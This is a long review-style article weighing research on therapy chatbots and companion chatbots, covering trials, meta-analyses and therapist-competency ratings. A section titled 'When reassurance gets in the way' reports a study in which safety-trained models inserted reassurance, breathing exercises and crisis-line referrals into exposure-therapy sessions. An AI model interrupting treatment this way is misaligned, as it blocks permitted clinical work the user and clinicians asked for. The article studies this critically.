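Few such tests exist. Im and Woo reviewed 14 studies of CBT chatbots and found behavioural activation and **reappraisal** (seeing a situation differently) in most of them. In a trial of CBT-txt, a text-message programme for young adults with depression, participants whose thinking became less distorted or who became more active also tended to become less depressed. Both results fit CBT's account of how people recover, but the researchers did no formal mediation analysis, so the improvement in mood may have come first.

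An experiment with AI-generated pictures gives somewhat better evidence for reappraisal. In *Visually grounded emotion regulation via diffusion models and user-driven reappraisal*, people felt better when software illustrated their more positive reading of a scene than when they reappraised it without a picture. Adding a picture made no difference when people merely described the scene, so the benefit depended on the new interpretation. However, generating a picture from one prompt is very different from having a conversation. In *AI-Facilitated Cognitive Reappraisal via Socrates 2.0*, Held, Pridgen and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to a conversation, a system of several AI agents that guides users through Socratic dialogue. Their four-week feasibility study of 61 adults was too preliminary to establish how the dialogue works.

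**Exposure** reduces fear by having people face what they fear, and an LLM can play the other people in a feared social situation. *VChatter* (Zhang, Tsang and Peng, 2024) is a system for social anxiety in which one agent acts as a therapist and plans increasingly difficult situations, while other agents play the people the user has to talk to. Ten people used it for six days and reported less anxiety and loneliness, but the study was too small to separate the effect of exposure from that of attention or novelty.

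The design may also have made the exercise too easy. The agents were friendly and outgoing because survey respondents preferred them that way, but many people with social anxiety fear disapproval. The people who most need such a tool may also be the least keen on it. In the survey, respondents with severe symptoms rated the idea of a virtual agent 4.74 out of 7, compared with 6.33 among those with milder symptoms.

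**Disclosure** and **feeling heard** need no technique beyond listening. Therabot's lead researcher, Nicholas Jacobson, told Hepburn that users felt able to let their guard down because they knew the chatbot would not judge them. This may explain why people tell a chatbot things they keep from others, but it doesn't show that disclosure makes them better. *Perceived Support Is Not Psychological Change* argues that even when symptoms fall, the cause is uncertain, because the fall could come from expecting to improve, practising a skill, learning about one's condition or calming down for a while.

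*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* reports a trial in which people who used either a purpose-built therapy chatbot or ChatGPT improved more than people who used neither. ChatGPT may have used some of the therapy chatbot's techniques without being told to, or much of the benefit may come from having somewhere to talk.

In human psychotherapy, clients tend to do better when they report a stronger **therapeutic alliance**, meaning a bond with the therapist and agreement on goals and tasks. Chatbot users also report an alliance with the chatbot. Therabot's users rated theirs about 3.6 out of 5 on a standard questionnaire, which Im and Woo call moderate. *Evidence of Human-Level Bonds Established With a Digital Conversational Agent* used the same questionnaire with Woebot users three to five days after they registered. People who had given up on the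 app were probably less likely to answer, which would raise the average. Most of the trials in Im and Woo's review didn't measure alliance. In those that did, users could as easily have reported a strong alliance because they felt better as felt better because of the alliance.

Reappraisal and behavioural activation have the strongest supporting evidence, though much of it comes from decades of therapy with human therapists. That evidence applies to chatbots only if they deliver the techniques properly.

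### How well do LLMs deliver therapy?

Supervisors assess trainee therapists by scoring their sessions on standard scales, and researchers have begun to do the same with chatbots. *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which 65 university students with mild to moderate distress each had a 30-minute CBT session with an LLM. A second model tracked the time and the conversation, and signaled when the first should move to the next phase. Trained graduate students then scored the transcripts on the Cognitive Therapy Scale, where the maximum score is 66 and 40 counts as competent.

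The chatbot reached 40 in 30 of the 65 sessions. Its adjusted average was 38.1, compared with 40.3 for human therapists across earlier studies. It did better than the therapists on general skills such as empathy and collaboration, but worse on skills specific to CBT, such as identifying a client's key beliefs, guiding clients to their own discoveries and adapting the method to the person. A chatbot like this might therefore comfort Nadia very well but never ask about March.

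*Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models*, by Herbener, Zachariae and colleagues, found that the chatbot scored lower than human therapists overall, by a small but statistically significant margin (*d* = −0.30). The difference shrank to −0.08 and was no longer significant when the chatbot was compared with therapists in the six best studies. Compared with therapists in five medium-quality studies, the chatbot scored higher by 0.52. The overall deficit must therefore come largely from the remaining studies, presumably the weakest, in which therapists scored highest. This makes the comparison with the best studies more informative, although six studies are too few to show that chatbot and therapist are equal.

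The comparison has other weaknesses. The raters knew they were scoring an AI, and they applied a scale designed for audio and video to text. The therapists in the earlier studies may also have had more difficult clients. Herbener himself told Dolan that skill on such a scale is not the same as effectiveness. The variation between sessions is probably the most useful finding, because a user cannot know whether her session is one of the good ones.

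Kuhlmeier and colleagues found a similar divide between following a procedure and thinking about the client. Their chatbot held 48 sessions with simulated users. Ten psychotherapists and advanced trainees then scored the transcripts from 0 to 6 on a scale for behavioural activation. The chatbot completed all seven phases in every session and averaged 4.03, where 3 counts as satisfactory. It scored 5.42 for assessing mood but only 2.92 for explaining positive reinforcement, the idea that rewarding activities make further activity more likely.

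The experts' main criticism was that the chatbot didn't consider whether a proposed activity was suitable or realistic for the user. They also found the simulated users easy to deal with, rating their difficulty at just 1.23 out of 6. A real person with severe depression is much more likely to reply that nothing sounds worth doing.

Older results were worse. In one comparison, 75 mental health professionals and trainees read transcripts of text-based therapy by ChatGPT-3.5 and by a psychiatrist, without knowing that one therapist was an AI. Psychiatric News (2025) reports that 43% rated the psychiatrist very skilful and 16% said the same of ChatGPT. The test used one role-played patient and a model now several generations old, so it is mainly of historical interest.

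### When reassurance gets in the way

Some treatments work only if the patient stays uncomfortable for a while. In prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder, the patient relives the traumatic memory aloud while the therapist says little and regularly asks the patient to rate their distress. The patient learns that they can bear the distress without escaping it. If the therapist interrupts to soothe them, the patient may instead learn that the memory was too dangerous to face.

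Suhas BN, Sherrill and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* that safety training makes LLMs interrupt in this way because it rewards them for calming people and pointing them to help. They gave four models 250 moments from synthetic exposure sessions and had three other LLMs grade the replies. In one, a client reliving a car crash rates the distress at 8. The reference answer only asks for a new rating. Qwen told the client that they were safe in the room and began a breathing exercise, while Gemini Flash Lite also recommended emergency services or a crisis line. When another client relived a hostage-taking, Gemini responded as if the event were happening now and advised following the authorities' instructions.

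The first three score columns below cover the 175 moments one step below imminent risk, and a score of 1 is the best. The last column covers all 250 moments.

| Model | Acknowledged distress | Appropriate as therapy | Followed the protocol | Replies containing "you are safe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 34.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 41.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 36.8% |
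| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 1.6% |

The contrast between the first column and the next two is the paper's most useful result, because a test of warmth alone would have passed models that were disrupting the treatment. Reassurance can't be the whole problem, because GPT-OSS almost never told clients they were safe (last column) and did worst, while Sonnet did so in a third of its replies and did best.

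Scores were even lower for moments of imminent risk, but there were only six of these, and the paper reports Sonnet's appropriateness score for them as 0.72 in one place and 0.33 in another.

Suhas BN and colleagues also tested cognitive restructuring. On 146 ordinary exercises, all four models scored at least 0.93 overall. The researchers then added a mention of distress, such as thoughts of self-harm, to 29 mild scenarios. Graders found safety messages in 31% of Sonnet's replies, up from 0.7%, and GPT-OSS left more exercises unfinished. Qwen and Gemini barely changed. This is almost the reverse of the pattern in exposure therapy, which Sonnet had handled best and Qwen and Gemini had often disrupted, although the paper presents it as the same failure in a second therapy. It is also debatable whether Sonnet failed, because although its instructions ruled out crisis resources unless the danger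 was imminent, many human therapists would also check on a client who mentioned self-harm.

The study doesn't establish that safety training caused any of this, because it didn't test any models without that training for comparison. GPT-OSS, for example, may have cut its answers short simply because it is a small model. No clinicians graded the replies, and the AI graders' scores varied widely. The strictest gave an average of 0.52 for appropriateness and the most lenient gave 0.90, apparently because the lenient one graded the replies as ordinary supportive conversation.

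The conflict is still plausible, since general-purpose chatbots also reassured clients far more than therapists did in the comparison of their replies. Reassurance is often right, though. Someone alone at night with a flashback may well need to hear that they are safe, while a patient halfway through a planned exposure exercise may need a therapist who only asks them to rate their distress. Both people could type the same words, so the chatbot needs information about the situation. A developer can supply that context in the system prompt, then have clinicians trained in exposure check whether the chatbot acts on it.

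## Do therapy chatbots reduce depression and anxiety?

On average, people who use a therapy chatbot for a few weeks end up slightly less depressed than people who don't. The evidence that therapy chatbots reduce anxiety is weaker. Two trials from 2026 compared a therapy chatbot with something people could easily use instead (ChatGPT in one, a CBT workbook in the other), and neither found a clear advantage for the therapy chatbot.

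### How many studies measure symptoms?

SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes a review by Yining Hua and colleagues (2025), which sorted 160 studies of mental health chatbots from 2020 to 2024 into three tiers. Researchers use bench testing to check whether a chatbot works technically, as Kuhlmeier and colleagues did with simulated users, and pilot feasibility testing to find out whether people will use it. Only clinical efficacy testing measures whether symptoms improve.

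Of all the studies, 47% tested efficacy. Studies of LLM chatbots made up 45% of new studies in 2024, but only 16% of these tested efficacy, and 77% were still in early validation.

The 16% is a share of published studies, though people often misquote it as a share of chatbots. For example, Suhas BN and colleagues' paper on exposure therapy opens by stating that only 16% of LLM chatbot interventions have had rigorous efficacy testing. The share of products with such testing is probably lower, as SmarterArticles points out, because many apps never appear in a journal. But Hua and colleagues' count stops in 2024, before the Therabot trial and several others came out. A study in the top tier can also be weak, because even a small trial against a waitlist qualifies if it measures symptoms.

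### What did the main trials find?

The results of five trials depend heavily on who took part and what the comparison group got:

| Chatbot | Participants | Comparison | Length | Depression | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woebot (2017) | 70 students with symptoms | Information-only e-book | 2 weeks | Better by 0.44 | No clear difference |
| Therabot (2025) | 210 adults with clinically significant symptoms or at high risk of an eating disorder | Waitlist | 4 weeks | Better | Better |
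| ChatMind (2026) | 147 adults not in psychiatric treatment | ChatGPT, or questionnaires only | 3 weeks | Better than questionnaires only by 0.47, no clear difference from ChatGPT | No clear difference |
| Limbic Care (2026) | 540 adults with symptoms | CBT workbook | 6 weeks | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Health chatbot, probably Rosie (2026) | 400 pregnant people and new parents | Monthly children's books | 12 months | No clear difference | No clear difference |

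The Woebot study was the first randomised trial of a mental health chatbot, according to Im and Woo. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lists final results for only 56 of the 70 students, so about a fifth had apparently dropped out. The effect on depression was nearly medium-sized, but with groups of 31 and 25 students, chance alone could easily shift the effect size by 0.5 in either direction. The trial is now mainly of historical interest because it tested a rule-based chatbot that has since closed.

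The Therabot trial is the best-known test of an LLM therapy chatbot. SmarterArticles reports that users' symptoms fell by about 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for eating disorder concerns. Those percentages overstate the chatbot's effect because they include any improvement that would have happened without it.

Xi (2026) confirms in *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms* that Therabot users improved more than the waitlist group, and gives the evidence the top rating, "1 (Excellent)". That rating seems generous. The trial was randomised, but a waitlist is the easiest comparison to beat, and users knew they had the chatbot when they rated their own symptoms. Clinicians also monitored the trial, and the public can't download Therabot.

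In September 2026, Xi and SmarterArticles were still relying on the 2025 trial, which compared Therabot with a waitlist. A trial comparing Therabot with a workbook or ChatGPT would be much more informative than a second waitlist trial.

The longest of the five trials found no benefit. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the trial recruited people from racial and ethnic minorities across the United States who were pregnant or had a baby under six months old. After a year, the chatbot and comparison groups differed by 0.10 points on the GAD-7 for anxiety and 0.23 points on the PHQ-9 for depression. The 95% confidence interval for depression, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 1.05 points in the chatbot's favour to 0.59 points against it. *Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit* (Gallagher, 2026)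 reports that the groups also had similar shares of people with moderate to severe symptoms.

The trial is weak evidence against therapy chatbots, because its chatbot probably didn't offer therapy. The trial's size, entry rules and design match the registration in Veeva's *Rosie the Chatbot*, so the chatbot was probably Rosie. An earlier pilot study, *Rosie, a Health Education Question-and-Answer Chatbot for New Mothers*, describes Rosie as an app that answers questions about pregnancy, parenting and child development. Participants also didn't have to be depressed or anxious to join the trial, so many may have had few symptoms to reduce.

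The trial is evidence against the idea that access to a useful chatbot is enough to protect new parents' mental health. People who used it more had higher anxiety, but nobody knows whether anxious people asked more questions or the answers made people more anxious.

### Do therapy chatbots beat ChatGPT or a workbook?

*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* describes a trial of ChatMind, an LLM app that offers solution-focused brief therapy. The app identifies the user's problem and hopes, then guides the user towards a solution or a small first step. Researchers assigned 44 people to ChatMind and 60 to ChatGPT, which then ran mainly on GPT-4o. Another 43 only filled in questionnaires. Both chatbot groups were asked to have nine conversations, and the ChatGPT group was told to talk about whatever was bothering them, as if to a therapy chatbot.

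The trial's only clear benefit was on the PHQ-9, one of its two depression scales. Compared with people who only filled in questionnaires, the effect size was 0.47 for ChatMind users and 0.44 for ChatGPT users, a difference of about a fifth of a PHQ-9 point. On the second scale, which covers how far depression disrupts daily life, the effects were 0.25 and 0.12, too small to rule out chance. The results for anxiety (0.37 and 0.27) and well-being were also unclear.

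In the ChatMind group, 39% completed all nine sessions, compared with 62% in the ChatGPT group. The gap may reflect how the researchers counted sessions rather than a preference for ChatGPT. The app recorded when ChatMind users started a session, while ChatGPT users reported their own conversations. More people also dropped out of the ChatMind group. Those who finished with ChatMind may have been unusually persistent, so the main analysis kept everyone in their original group.

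Despite their similar scores, ChatMind could be noticeably better or worse than ChatGPT. The researchers planned the trial to detect only a very large effect, of 1.24, and with groups of 44 and 60, the margin of error is roughly 0.4 in either direction. The trial also doesn't show that everyday use of ChatGPT relieves depression, since these users had instructions, a schedule and reminder emails twice a week.

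McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026), in *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, ran a larger trial against self-help, testing what a chatbot adds to written CBT. Participants scored at least 7 on the GAD-7 or 9 on the PHQ-9 and weren't seeing a therapist. The researchers gave 322 of them Limbic Care, an LLM app, and 218 a digital workbook. Both contained the same CBT lessons and exercises in the same order, with a choice of courses on low mood, worry or sleep. The workbook presented the exercises as text, pictures and blank boxes, while the app turned them into a conversation and offered open-ended emotional support.

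App users opened their material 2.4 times as often as workbook users and spent 3.8 times as long on it, but depression and anxiety fell by about the same amount in both groups. With groups this large, the margin of error is roughly 0.2, so the trial would probably have detected a medium-sized advantage. Usage is therefore a poor substitute for measuring symptoms, even when people spend the time on real CBT exercises. Because the trial had no untreated group, it can't show whether both products helped or people in both groups got better on their own.

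Some of the researchers work at Limbic, which developed the app. The researchers had predicted that the app would relieve symptoms more than the workbook did, so bias in the company's favour is unlikely to explain this result. Their most encouraging finding is that anxiety fell more among people who chose the app's guided therapy sessions. But those people may have been more motivated, in which case they might also have done well with the workbook.

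It is probably easier for a chatbot to outperform a text that only gives information than one that teaches the same exercises. Five of the ten trials that Yuan and colleagues reviewed, including the Woebot trial, used a book or e-book as the comparison. They also cite a one-week trial in which a CBT chatbot, XiaoE, helped Chinese students with depressive symptoms more than an e-book did. A chatbot can therefore help more than some reading material, but McFadyen and colleagues found no sign in their trial that conversation makes CBT exercises work better.

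### What do the pooled trials show?

A meta-analysis averages the results of many trials, giving more weight to the more precise ones. *Systematic review and meta analysis of chatbots* (Sohn, Ha and colleagues, 2026) covered the widest range, with 39 trials comparing any kind of chatbot with any alternative. Two other reviews considered only generative AI, which composes new replies. *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) pooled 14 trials. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the other review, which covered 20 trials and appeared in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* (JMIR) in November 2026.

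*Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) looked at CBT chatbots for adults with symptoms, as did Yuan and colleagues. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) pooled trials that measured depression with the PHQ-9.

In the table below, positive numbers favour the chatbot, and the brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

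| Review | Trials | Depression | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, December 2025 | 14, generative AI | 0.30 (0.004 to 0.59) for all symptoms together | Included in the same figure |
| Sohn and colleagues, March 2026 | 39, any chatbot | 0.31 (0.17 to 0.46) | 0.28 (0.05 to 0.51) |
| Gong and colleagues, May 2026 | 29, CBT | 0.55 (0.40 to 0.70) | 0.26 (0.14 to 0.37) |
| Huang and colleagues, June 2026 | 11, AI-driven | 0.46 (−0.10 to 1.02) | Not pooled |
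| Yuan and colleagues, November 2026 | 10, CBT | 0.40 (0.17 to 0.62) | 0.03 (−0.09 to 0.15) |
| JMIR review, as summarised by Yesil, November 2026 | 20, generative AI | 0.21 (0.02 to 0.41) | 0.14 (−0.02 to 0.31) |

Most other reviews found effects in the same range. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* found an effect of 0.35 on overall distress among adolescents and young adults. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* lists a review of 18 trials that found effects of 0.26 on depression and 0.19 on anxiety. Sohn and colleagues cite some higher effects from earlier years, including 0.82 for depression in a 2024 review.

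All these averages favour chatbots, but they aren't independent, because the reviews share many trials. For example, all ten trials that Yuan and colleagues reviewed are among the 39 that Sohn and colleagues reviewed.

Effects also vary widely between trials. Gong and colleagues calculated a 95% prediction interval, which estimates where the true effect would fall in a new, similar trial. For depression, it runs from −0.13 (slight harm) to 1.23 (a very large benefit). Zhang and colleagues' interval is even wider, from −0.85 to 1.67. An average of 0.3 therefore gives little idea of how well any particular chatbot works.

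### Why do the reviews disagree?

Reviews reach different results partly because their participants differ. Sohn and colleagues found an effect on depression of 0.64 in clinical samples, 0.34 in people with milder symptoms and 0.07 in healthy people. Someone who scores 2 on the PHQ-9 can improve by only 2 points, so a review that includes many healthy volunteers will tend to find a smaller effect.

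Regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to move closer to the average on a second test, should happen equally in both groups of a randomised trial, so it shouldn't create a difference between them. Sohn and colleagues nevertheless warn that it might explain some of this pattern. A bigger problem is that the ten trials they count as clinical include people with insomnia, diabetes, irritable bowel syndrome and chronic pain, and one tested a chatbot meant to improve smiling and speech in Parkinson's disease. The figure of 0.64 therefore doesn't estimate how well chatbots treat clinical depression.

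Reviewers disagree about whether participants in some trials had symptoms. Gong and colleagues criticise an earlier review for including two trials whose participants had none at the start, one with health workers in Malawi and one that tested Woebot after childbirth. Yuan and colleagues included both trials, which supplied 639 of their 1,301 participants. They describe the new mothers as clinically diagnosed, while Sohn and colleagues class them as a general postpartum population. Including these two trials may be one reason Yuan and colleagues found a smaller effect on depression than Gong and colleagues did.

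The mix of comparison groups can also change a review's average. Suppose chatbots beat a waitlist by 0.5 and a workbook by 0.1. In a review that weights all trials equally, 15 waitlist trials and 5 workbook trials would give an average of 0.4. With 5 waitlist trials and 15 workbook trials, the average would be 0.2, even though the chatbots were no less effective.

Sohn and colleagues found that the effect did not differ significantly between types of comparison group, but their trials also varied in many other ways, which could hide a difference. Zhang and colleagues excluded trials whose comparison group used a chatbot, so their average can't show whether a therapy chatbot works better than ChatGPT. The JMIR review apparently included some comparisons between chatbots, which may help explain its lower figure.

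It is less clear whether LLMs work better than older designs. Most of the trials in Sohn and colleagues' review tested retrieval-based chatbots, which choose from replies people wrote in advance, and only eight tested generative ones. The effects of the two kinds didn't differ significantly. The effect of the generative chatbots wasn't statistically significant, but eight trials may be too few to detect a modest benefit.

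The labels "retrieval-based" and "generative" are also unreliable. Sohn and colleagues class XiaoE as retrieval-based and another Chinese chatbot, XiaoNan, as generative, while Yuan and colleagues do the reverse. Some trials of generative chatbots didn't test therapy at all. Zhang and colleagues' 14 trials include an English-speaking course and a study in which ChatGPT gave information to patients deciding whether to consent to knee surgery. A trial comparing scripted and LLM versions of one CBT programme in the same population would answer the question much better than comparisons across such different studies.

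### How much depends on the statistics?

The reviews calculated effect sizes in different ways. Sohn and colleagues compared the groups' final scores and divided the difference by the spread of scores. Gong and colleagues compared the groups' changes since the start and appear to have divided by the spread of those changes. Changes often vary less than scores do, because people who start with high scores tend to finish with fairly high ones.

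If people's first and last scores have the same standard deviation and a correlation of r, the standard deviation of the changes is √(2(1 − r)) times as large. Gong and colleagues used r = 0.85 for depression when a trial didn't report the necessary figures, which gives √0.3, or about 0.55. A standard deviation of 5 points in PHQ-9 scores then becomes about 2.74 points in changes. The same 1.5-point benefit would have an effect size of 1.5 / 5 = 0.30 using the standard deviation of scores and 1.5 / 2.74 = 0.55 using the standard deviation of changes.

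These almost exactly match the averages in the two reviews (0.31 and 0.55), though partly by luck, because the reviews included different trials and r varies between them. But much of the apparent disagreement may come from how the reviews calculated their results rather than from the chatbots.

The method used to calculate the 95% interval also affects whether a review's result counts as statistically significant. Most of these reviews used a random-effects model, which assumes that the true effect varies between trials. It weights each trial by 1 / (v + τ²), where v is the uncertainty in that trial's result and τ² (tau squared) is the variation in true effects between trials. The standard 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the average. This interval treats τ² as known, but researchers have to estimate it, and the estimate is poor when there are few trials.

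The Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman correction allows for this by recalculating the standard error from how widely the results scatter around the average, and by replacing the multiplier of 1.96 with a larger one that depends on the number of trials. In the JMIR review, the standard error for depression rises from about 0.10 to 0.12 and the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.09. The estimate remains 0.21, but the interval widens from (0.02, 0.41) to (−0.04, 0.46). It now includes zero, so the result is no longer statistically significant.

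The corrected interval is safer to use for 20 such varied trials, but it doesn't show that chatbots have no effect, because it includes everything from no benefit to a nearly medium-sized one. Sohn and colleagues and Gong and colleagues also applied the correction, and their results remained significant. Huang and colleagues' result did not, although their estimate of 0.46 is more than twice the JMIR review's. Even an effect of that size is uncertain when there are only 11 trials and their results vary widely.

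### Which weaknesses do all the reviews share?

Most of the trials are open to bias. Sohn and colleagues rated 35 of their 39 trials at high risk, and Yesil reports that the JMIR review rated 14 of 20 at high risk and only two at low risk. The main problem is that participants know whether they have a chatbot and also rate their own symptoms. After a month with a friendly app, someone unsure whether to answer "several days" or "more than half the days" may choose the milder answer. Interviews by clinicians who don't know which group a person was in would reduce this bias, and Sohn and colleagues recommend that future trials use clinician ratings.

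Published trials may also be more favourable than unpublished ones. Reviewers check for this by seeing whether small trials report larger effects than big ones, since small trials with disappointing results are the easiest to leave unpublished. Sohn and colleagues found this pattern for depression but not for anxiety. The review of adolescents and young adults also found the pattern, though its estimate of the number of missing trials was zero. These checks are less accurate when trials vary as much as these do. Still, the true average effect on depression is more likely to be below 0.31 than above it.

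The evidence for a lasting benefit is much weaker than the evidence for a brief one. Few trials followed people for long after the chatbot period ended. In Gong and colleagues' review, the effect on depression fell from 0.55 to 0.32 at follow-up, and the effect on anxiety was no longer statistically significant. Some of that fall may again come from the method, because the reviewers assumed a lower correlation (0.73) at follow-up. If the assumed correlations held in every trial, the benefit relative to the ordinary spread of scores would have fallen only from about 0.30 to 0.24. SmarterArticles also cites a 2024 study by Zhong and colleagues that found no substantial effect on depression or anxiety after three months.

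### How much relief is an effect of 0.21?

Multiplying an effect size by the standard deviation converts it into points on a questionnaire. If PHQ-9 scores have a standard deviation of 5, an effect of 0.21 is 0.21 × 5 = 1.05 points. With a standard deviation of 6, it is about 1.3 points. In either case, someone who would have scored 12 without the chatbot would score about 11 with it and stay in the moderate range. One point is the difference between having trouble sleeping on "more than half the days" and on "several days", with every other answer unchanged.

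The corrected interval for the same effect runs from 0.2 points worse to 2.3 points better. The year-long trial of new parents couldn't rule out a benefit of up to 1.05 points, so its result is compatible with an effect as small as the JMIR review's average.

If one chatbot user and one person from the comparison group were picked at random, the chatbot user would be less depressed in about 56 of 100 such pairs, compared with 50 if chatbots had no effect. This assumes that scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points in both groups. The difference between the two people then averages 1.05 points in the chatbot user's favor, with a standard deviation of 5 × √2, or about 7.1. Zero is therefore 1.05 / 7.1 = 0.15 standard deviations below the average difference, and about 56% of values on a bell curve lie above that point. Sohn and colleagues' average of 0.31 corresponds to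 about 59 of 100 pairs.

A pooled average improvement of one point could mean that every user improved by one point, or that one in five improved by five points and the rest didn't change. The second result would matter a great deal to those who benefited. The average could also include people who got worse.

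## Do companion chatbots relieve loneliness?

Talking to a companion chatbot can make people feel less lonely for a while. Trials lasting two to four weeks have found no lasting effect on loneliness, good or bad. Surveys that followed people for a year link heavier use with lower well-being and, on one measure, with more loneliness, but they can't show that the chatbots were the cause.

### What does one conversation do?

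*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) summarizes experiments that De Freitas and his colleagues published in 2024. People felt less lonely immediately after talking to a companion chatbot. The conversations reduced loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing a journal did, and about as much as talking to a human stranger, seemingly mainly because people felt heard.

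Over a week of daily use, the conversations relieved people's loneliness somewhat, but the relief didn't build up from day to day. As a hypothetical example, someone whose loneliness fell from 60 to 50 during Monday's conversation would start Tuesday's near 60 again.

The psychologist Nicholas Epley disputes that these conversations create a connection. He told Fortune (2026) that talking to a chatbot doesn't give people the sense of being known by another person, "because, in the end, there's nothing there". The two views may be compatible, since someone can feel heard during a chat and still have nobody to call. Loneliness questionnaires measure that lack of company, with items about feeling left out or lacking companionship.

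### What happens after weeks of use?

Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia (UBC) randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks. Some texted a chatbot called Sam, some texted another first-year student they didn't know, and the rest wrote a one-sentence journal entry. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes Sam as a caring friend that listened, validated feelings and checked in. Students who chatted with Sam were in a less negative mood afterward than those who journaled, but after two weeks they were no less lonely. Only the students who texted a person were less lonely, by about 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

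Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, so a lack of warmth doesn't explain the result. Li suspects that people also need to give support, which they can't do for a chatbot. Students were more likely to reciprocate when their partner was a person.

De Freitas offers other explanations. The human pairs had met briefly in person beforehand, and a fellow student can introduce you to other people. He also says it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. This is probably his weakest objection, because in a much larger trial, giving a chatbot a memory made no difference to users' emotional or social health. Li (2025), in *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, calls the result "initial evidence", which is fair for one trial of students who had plenty of potential friends nearby.

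In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 adults either to chat with Replika, a commercial companion chatbot, or to play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks, and checked compliance with screenshots. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, which includes feeling that you belong in your community. Replika users reported a stronger wish for company and support than the word-game group after one week (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale) and after two, but not after three.

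Replika users who saw the chatbot as more humanlike tended to say that it had helped their relationships with family and friends more. Guingrich and Graziano argue that people who want company are more likely to see the chatbot as humanlike, which increases its effect on their social lives. In their mediation analysis, this indirect path accounts for 0.54 × 0.30 = 0.16 of the total association of 0.29 between wanting company and reported social effects, or a little over half. But the researchers didn't randomly assign anyone to see Replika as humanlike, and scores on the social health questionnaire showed no such pattern. Users who liked the chatbot may simply have given it more credit for improving their relationships.

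*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a 28-day trial, run with OpenAI, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice of topic. None of these conditions had a significant effect on outcomes such as loneliness.

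In a randomised trial of ChatGPT, people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. Because participants decided for themselves how much extra time to spend with it, this finding is no stronger than a survey result. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so it also can't show whether using ChatGPT was better or worse for them than using no chatbot.

By contrast, De Freitas cites a six-week study in which students with a wellness-oriented companion became less lonely than students without one and felt more connected to their university. However, the comparison group was given no alternative program, and an app designed around well-being may help more than one designed for company.

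### What if a chatbot tries harder to be a friend?

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a companion's warmth matters by adjusting it directly. The "relationship-seeking" chatbot joked, claimed feelings and experiences, disclosed more about itself over time and showed interest in the user. At the other extreme, the chatbot was cold and formal.

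An LLM processes text in layers, and each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. Kirk and colleagues collected thousands of pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and one distant, and used them to train a steering vector, a list of numbers that can be added to a layer's activations. The program replaces the activations, h, with h + λv, where v is the steering vector and λ (lambda) is the dose. A positive dose makes relationship-seeking replies more likely, and a negative dose makes distant replies more likely. If two of the activations were 2.0 and −1.0 and the matching numbers in v were 0.4 and 0.6, a dose of 0.5 would change the activations to 2.2 and −0.7, and a dose of −0.5 would change them to 1.8 and −1.3.

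The researchers could have written "be friendly" in the system prompt, but users can persuade a model to ignore such instructions. When simulated users asked for a change of manner in tests, prompted models shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point. However, the steering in these tests was stronger than any used in the trial.

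The main trial used five doses: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss emotional topics or UK policy, with a chatbot that did or didn't remember earlier conversations. The participants, the same 2,028 UK adults as in the AI Security Institute's survey of emotional and social use, talked to Llama-3.1-70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a separate trial, 1,506 other people had a single conversation and, about a month later, answered questions.

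The table compares the two relationship-seeking doses with the two negative doses. The first five rows show points on 100-point scales, and the last two show effect sizes with 95% confidence intervals.

| Outcome | Average difference | Over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | Advantage shrank from 11 to 4 |
| Mood after a conversation | +2.5 | Lift faded |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 | Fell in both groups, faster with relationship-seeking versions |
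| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose in both groups, faster with relationship-seeking versions |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Measured at the start and end |
| Emotional health | 0.00 (−0.05 to 0.05) | Measured at the start and end |
| Social health | 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10) | Measured at the start and end |

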